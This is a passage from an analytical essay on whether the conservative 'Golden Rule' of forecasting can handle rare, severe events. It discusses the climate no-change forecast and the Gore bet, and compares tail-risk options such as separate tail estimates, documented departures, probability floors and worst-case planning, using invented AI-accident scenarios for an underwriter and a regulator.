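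Paul Goodwin, who had reviewed the forecasting of rare events with Wright, worried about this kind of misreading. In *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, he argues that the terms "golden rule" and "conservative" may mislead people. He finds good evidence for several of the principles, but wants research on how far they apply to probability forecasts and to interval forecasts, which give a range that the outcome should fall in. He adds that forecasters may have good reasons to depart from the checklist.

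Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, looked for counterexamples to the rule. They first compared standard methods on 998 monthly series from an earlier forecasting competition. On stable series, where the same methods kept doing well, ARIMA, a more complex method, did about 35% better than simpler ones such as basic exponential smoothing. They then forecast the price of petrol from past petrol and oil prices, housing starts and unemployment. The checklist recommends damping the weights of such causes, which at the extreme means weighting them all equally. Equal weights mostly did worse than ordinary regression, especially with longer samples and for forecasts further ahead.

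They concluded that the rule suits the "average" situation and that forecasters shouldn't apply it automatically. They thought the details mattered most for counts that are often zero, such as monthly sales of a rarely needed spare part. The underwriter's count of $100 billion losses is an extreme case, because every entry is zero.

Green and colleagues replied that the best method in the first test was a damped trend on seasonally adjusted data, which follows most of the checklist and beat ARIMA in all eight groups of series. Fildes and Petropoulos had counted the same method as only partly conservative. Tests like this can't settle much as long as the two sides disagree about which methods follow the rule.

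### The authors' reply on rare events

Green and colleagues agree with Soyer and Hogarth that failing to forecast an improbable event can be dire for the people who rely on the forecast. They blame regression models, which tend to omit a cause when data on it are missing or it has hardly varied in the past. The underwriter could easily make this mistake. If few companies shared an AI system during her five years, she can't use a regression on those years to estimate what happens when most of them do. Green and colleagues recommend the index method, in which the forecaster takes the important causes and their effects from earlier research instead of estimating them from the data at hand. This would help her include the right causes, though she would still have to turn an index score into a probability.

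They also divide the work between forecasters and decision-makers. Forecasters should provide expected values and confidence intervals for costs and benefits. Decision-makers should use these without adjusting them for their own opinions about "what unusual things might happen", because such adjustments usually reduce accuracy.

Some critics call the precautionary principle illogical because extreme warming and extreme cooling could both be disastrous, so the principle would require action against both, and the two efforts would work against each other. This is a good objection to a principle that ignores probabilities, but it has little force against a decision-maker who thinks one disaster is a hundred times as likely as the other.

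The reply ends with a concession that researchers still need to find out whether the rule applies to estimates of uncertainty.

### What the concession leaves standing

The evidence on point forecasts still holds despite the concession, so the underwriter should still expect the checklist to help her forecast how many ordinary incidents will happen next year.

The division of labour also seems right, provided that the forecaster's expected values include rare, severe losses. Her ordinary incidents cost $200 million a year, and her weighted tail curves gave a 0.14% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. If she counts each such loss as exactly $100 billion, they add $140 million a year, which brings the expected total to $340 million. A forecaster who averages the past five years will report $200 million, and none of the 28 guidelines gives a method for estimating the other $140 million.

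The confidence interval doesn't help either. A 95% interval for next year's losses leaves out the most extreme 5% of outcomes, so a loss with a 0.14% chance falls outside it. The forecaster could produce excellent intervals for her whole career without telling anyone about that loss.

If the forecaster omits the event and the decision-maker follows the advice not to adjust the forecast, nobody accounts for the event. The evidence against adjustments comes from ordinary forecasts, such as those in Goodwin's sales experiment, where people who had to pick a reason for adjusting made smaller errors. A documented correction for an event that the model can't represent therefore seems much safer than adjusting freely, which led to larger errors in that experiment.

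Green and colleagues also defend caution when the forecast period is longer than the historical record. They argue that five years of data cannot justify much confidence in a forecast of dramatic change 50 years ahead. This is true, but five years of data justify just as little confidence that nothing dramatic will happen.

The claim that the Golden Rule applies to all forecasting problems is weakened the most. The advice to use everything people know makes as much sense for a probability as for a sales figure. But the average error reduction of 31% comes from tests of point forecasts, so it isn't evidence that the rule works for tail events.

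### A no-change forecast of global temperature

Two of the rule's authors had already applied it to a severe outcome. Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, examined the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and judged that these methods broke all 19 relevant guidelines. They considered the causes of climate change, including the role of carbon dioxide, too disputed for a causal model, so they forecast that global temperature would have no trend for the next 100 years and would stay within half a degree Celsius of its 2013 average. They concluded that there was no need to worry about climate change, "nor reason to take action".

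Their main evidence was a test on temperatures from 1851 to 1975. They compared a no-change forecast with a forecast of 0.03°C of warming a year, the rate in the IPCC's business-as-usual projection. For forecasts 11 to 100 years ahead, the warming forecast's average error was about eight times that of the no-change forecast. *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making* (Green, Armstrong and Soon, 2009) had reported a similar result.

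Green and Armstrong argue that the rate should apply to the whole period because carbon dioxide had been rising exponentially since the Industrial Revolution. But people burned far less fuel in 1851 than the IPCC projected they would in the future. The test also ends just before the recent warming began, so it leaves out the years in which temperature departed from the earlier record. In *Green and Armstrong’s scientific forecast*, a post on a blog by climate scientists, Gavin (2007) objected that the IPCC's projections had already done better than a no-change model.

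Green and Armstrong also collected 26 past environmental alarms they considered similar and judged all of them false. Even if they were right about every one, Laplace's rule would give the next alarm a 1 in 28 chance (3.6%) of being true, which an underwriter would not ignore if the potential loss were severe.

In 2007 Armstrong also put the no-change forecast to a public test by challenging Al Gore, the former US vice president, to a ten-year bet on it. Armstrong estimated his chance of losing at one in three, because temperatures vary so much over a decade. In *A friendly bet on global warming*, he recalls telling Gore's side that nothing new was happening, so the government had no need to act. Gore declined, but Armstrong tracked the bet anyway, using warming of 3°C a century as a stand-in for Gore's forecast. He scored it with satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere from the University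 of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH).

By May 2014 the warming forecast's errors were 27% larger than those of the no-change forecast. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet academic says* reports that Armstrong declared victory after the ten-year bet ended in 2017, because the no-change forecast had been closer in more months. The warming forecast had been closer in the last two years, which Armstrong called an anomaly. He offered to extend the bet for another decade.

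Gavin (2021), in *Don’t climate bet against the house*, found that the satellite record had warmed by more than 0.3°C a decade from 2007 to 2020. Armstrong's monthly score still slightly favoured no change, but a version using annual averages already favoured warming. Gavin also notes that the IPCC's 2007 forecasts were closer to 0.2°C a decade than to the 0.3°C in the bet.

Warming has continued since then. *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) puts that month at 0.53°C above the 1991–2020 average and the trend since 1979 at 0.16°C a decade. If that trend continues, the temperature will be half a degree above its 2013 level by the mid-2040s and 1.6°C above it by 2113. The Met Office's *2025 continues series of world's three warmest years* reports that 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest years in a surface record that begins in 1850.

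The forecast has most of a century left to run, but the evidence so far is against it. The long-run satellite trend is also well below the 0.3°C a decade that Armstrong chose to bet against. A forecast of 0.2°C a decade would have been closer to that trend than either forecast in the bet.

According to Gavin, the people who won other climate bets mostly relied on simple projections of what drives the climate and how it responds. Such a projection is conservative under the broad rule, even though it predicts continued change, because it follows from established knowledge. Green and Armstrong reached the narrow rule's forecast by judging the causal knowledge too disputed to use. Someone forecasting AI accidents or misuse could dismiss almost any engineer's warning the same way, because AI experts disagree about so much.

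They also went directly from a central forecast to a decision, though in their later reply they say forecasters should leave decisions to others. To judge whether governments should act, a decision-maker would have needed to know the probability of large warming and the cost of preventing it.

### Conservative predictions and conservative decisions

A similar step from forecast to decision came up in an online discussion of why machine-learning researchers seemed so calm about AI risk. One contributor argued that many of them confuse conservative predictions with conservative decisions. A prediction that AI will have modest effects sounds conservative, but a company that takes precautions only against modest effects is gambling that the prediction is right.

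Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, illustrated the difference in 2001 with a toll bridge. A conservative investor assumes that half the expected number of drivers will pay to cross, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. An insurer could likewise assume low sales of AI policies when planning her budget and large claims when setting her reserves.

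The contributor cited a 2022 survey in which 48% of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The contributor thought people in the field were not acting as if they believed those numbers.

Another participant doubted that most researchers had any such belief. In this participant's view, researchers distrust abstract arguments so strongly that they never consider extinction a possibility. They will give a number in a survey, but it doesn't reflect a settled opinion. Only about 17% of the people invited answered the survey, so those who did may also have been unusually worried. The same participant thought the distinction better fitted the early months of COVID-19, when many experts accepted that masks might help but didn't recommend them because the evidence was weak.

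The two explanations call for different remedies. A regulator who receives an estimate of 0.14% and ignores it needs a better way of making decisions. If the underwriter never considered the $100 billion loss, the regulator will receive a forecast of $200 million and may not notice the omission, even if he is very cautious. Changing the forecasting rule can fix only the second problem.

### Five options and two threats

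We can test possible changes on two invented threats with no precedent in the underwriter's record. In the first, hundreds of companies have started using the same AI system, which has a 0.4% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. In the second, a firm that sells monitoring software falsely claims that AI hotel-booking assistants could bring down the financial system.

The regulator can require a safeguard against either threat. As before, each safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the risk, so his break-even probability is still 0.1%. The safeguard for the shared system would save $150 million a year on average after its cost, while the one for the booking assistants would waste $50 million a year. Neither the underwriter nor the regulator knows the true probabilities. Engineers who study the two threats estimate 0.2% for the shared system and one in a million for the booking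 assistants.

| Option | Figure for the shared system | Figure for the booking assistants | Average yearly result | Result with 100 such false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule unchanged | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Add a separate tail estimate | 0.2% | 1 in a million | $150 million gained | $150 million gained |
| Allow documented departures | 0.2% if documented, otherwise 0 | 0 | $150 million gained, or $0 | $150 million gained, or $0 |
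| Set a floor of 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% or less | $0 | $0 |
| Plan for the worst case | none needed | none needed | $100 million gained | $4.85 billion lost |

The results leave out the cost of making the estimates.

### Keeping the rule unchanged

Green and colleagues hold this position, and think forecasters can adopt the rule without waiting for more research. The rule takes few resources to apply and protects the regulator from every false alarm. The zeros in the table are based on the assumption that the forecaster follows the narrow rule's recommendation to project the record forward.

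A careful forecaster who follows the broad rule would consult the engineers and learn about the shared system. But her best single guess leaves out the 0.2%, and the rule doesn't require her to report it separately, so the regulator is protected only if she chooses to.

### A separate estimate for the tail

Under this option, the forecaster uses the conservative rule for her central forecast and must also report the probability that losses will exceed a stated amount. Goodwin's question about probability forecasts suggests something similar. Green and colleagues ask for expected values, which partly serves the same purpose because a forecaster can't calculate them correctly without estimating the tail.

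The broad rule permits this option, since none of its guidelines forbids a second number. Armstrong and colleagues want forecasters to report intervals as well as expected values. They also tell forecasters to test enough alternative hypotheses that a sceptic couldn't name a plausible and important one they had missed.

The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. The engineers' figure for the shared system is half the true one, but it still leads to the right decision. Their figure for the booking assistants would have to be a thousand times higher before the regulator bought the useless safeguard. But a panel that had to answer in whole percentages could make an error that large.

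This option takes more time and staff than the others. If each assessment cost $1 million, checking the shared system and 100 false alarms would cost $101 million once, less than the first year's gain from the safeguard. The option would be harder to justify if only one alarm in a thousand were real. The estimates are also difficult to check, and if the engineers had estimated 0.02% for the shared system, the regulator would have done nothing.

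### Departures for documented changes

Armstrong and colleagues already allow a forecaster to depart from the record when she has evidence that its causes have changed, and the broad rule requires her to do so. For example, they would not damp a trend that is likely to strengthen because of a much better product or the removal of a tariff.

Contracts could show that hundreds of companies now depend on the shared system. But the firm selling monitoring software could also produce contracts, because hotels are buying booking assistants. The forecaster should therefore ask for evidence of both the change and how it would lead to the harm. The firm has no evidence of how booking assistants would lead to the harm, because they have no access to the systems that banks depend on.

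Documentation alone won't help if the forecast is a single number, so the gain shown in the table also requires a separate tail estimate.

The amount of evidence a forecaster needs should depend on how far she wants to move her probability. Suppose she starts at 1 in 10,000 and finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. Her estimate rises to about 0.2%, which is enough to justify the safeguard. She would still be very surprised if the disaster happened, but if she waited for enough evidence to predict it, she would act far too late.

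This option works least well for threats that have no written record, such as an undiscovered flaw or an attack that a criminal is still planning. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which causes count as documented, as the temperature forecast showed. A reviewer who had no part in the forecast could make that decision instead.

### A probability floor

Under a floor, forecasters must give a reason for any estimate below a set level, such as 0.01% a year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's proposed correction for flawed models has a similar effect, because even a small chance that the model is wrong keeps the estimate above zero.

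At a forecast probability of 0.01%, the safeguard for the shared system prevents an expected loss of only $5 million a year, so the regulator won't pay $50 million for it. A floor above 0.1% on the forecast probability would make him buy that safeguard, but it would also make him buy one against every false alarm the forecaster couldn't rebut. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a forecaster who never goes below 1% illustrates the risk of floors, because ordinary scores barely penalise the exaggeration.

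Requiring forecasters to give a reason for going below the floor is more useful than the floor itself. A forecaster who wants to write zero for the shared system has to justify it, and five years without an incident is a weak justification. For the booking assistants, she can justify a figure well below the floor by pointing out that they can't reach the banks' systems.

A floor on each scenario also rewards people for inventing more scenarios. A hundred versions of the hotel story at 0.01% each would add up to about 1%. It is better to apply the floor to the total probability of a $100 billion loss from any cause.

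The broad rule permits a floor only because of this exception for stated reasons. Without the exception, a forecaster would sometimes have to report a probability higher than established knowledge supports. The exception also fits the checklist's guideline that forecasters fully disclose their data and methods.

### Planning for the worst case

Supporters of the strong precautionary principle would replace the forecast with a plan for the worst outcome. Yudkowsky similarly would rather AI engineers assume a more powerful system than a less powerful one. Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle only to risks of ruin, which don't include a $100 billion loss. The broad rule doesn't permit replacing the forecast with a worst-case plan, because doing so discards what people know about how likely each outcome is.

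The policy would protect the regulator from the shared system even if every forecaster had missed the danger, but he would also pay for precautions against the booking assistants. Catching one real threat saves as much as three false alarms cost, so the policy loses money if more than three in four alarms are false.

Worst cases can also call for opposite measures. In one scenario, banks might have to switch off the shared AI system before it fails. In another, criminals use AI to attack banks that have no AI defences, so banks need to keep the system running. The regulator can't prepare fully for both, so he has to consider which is more likely.
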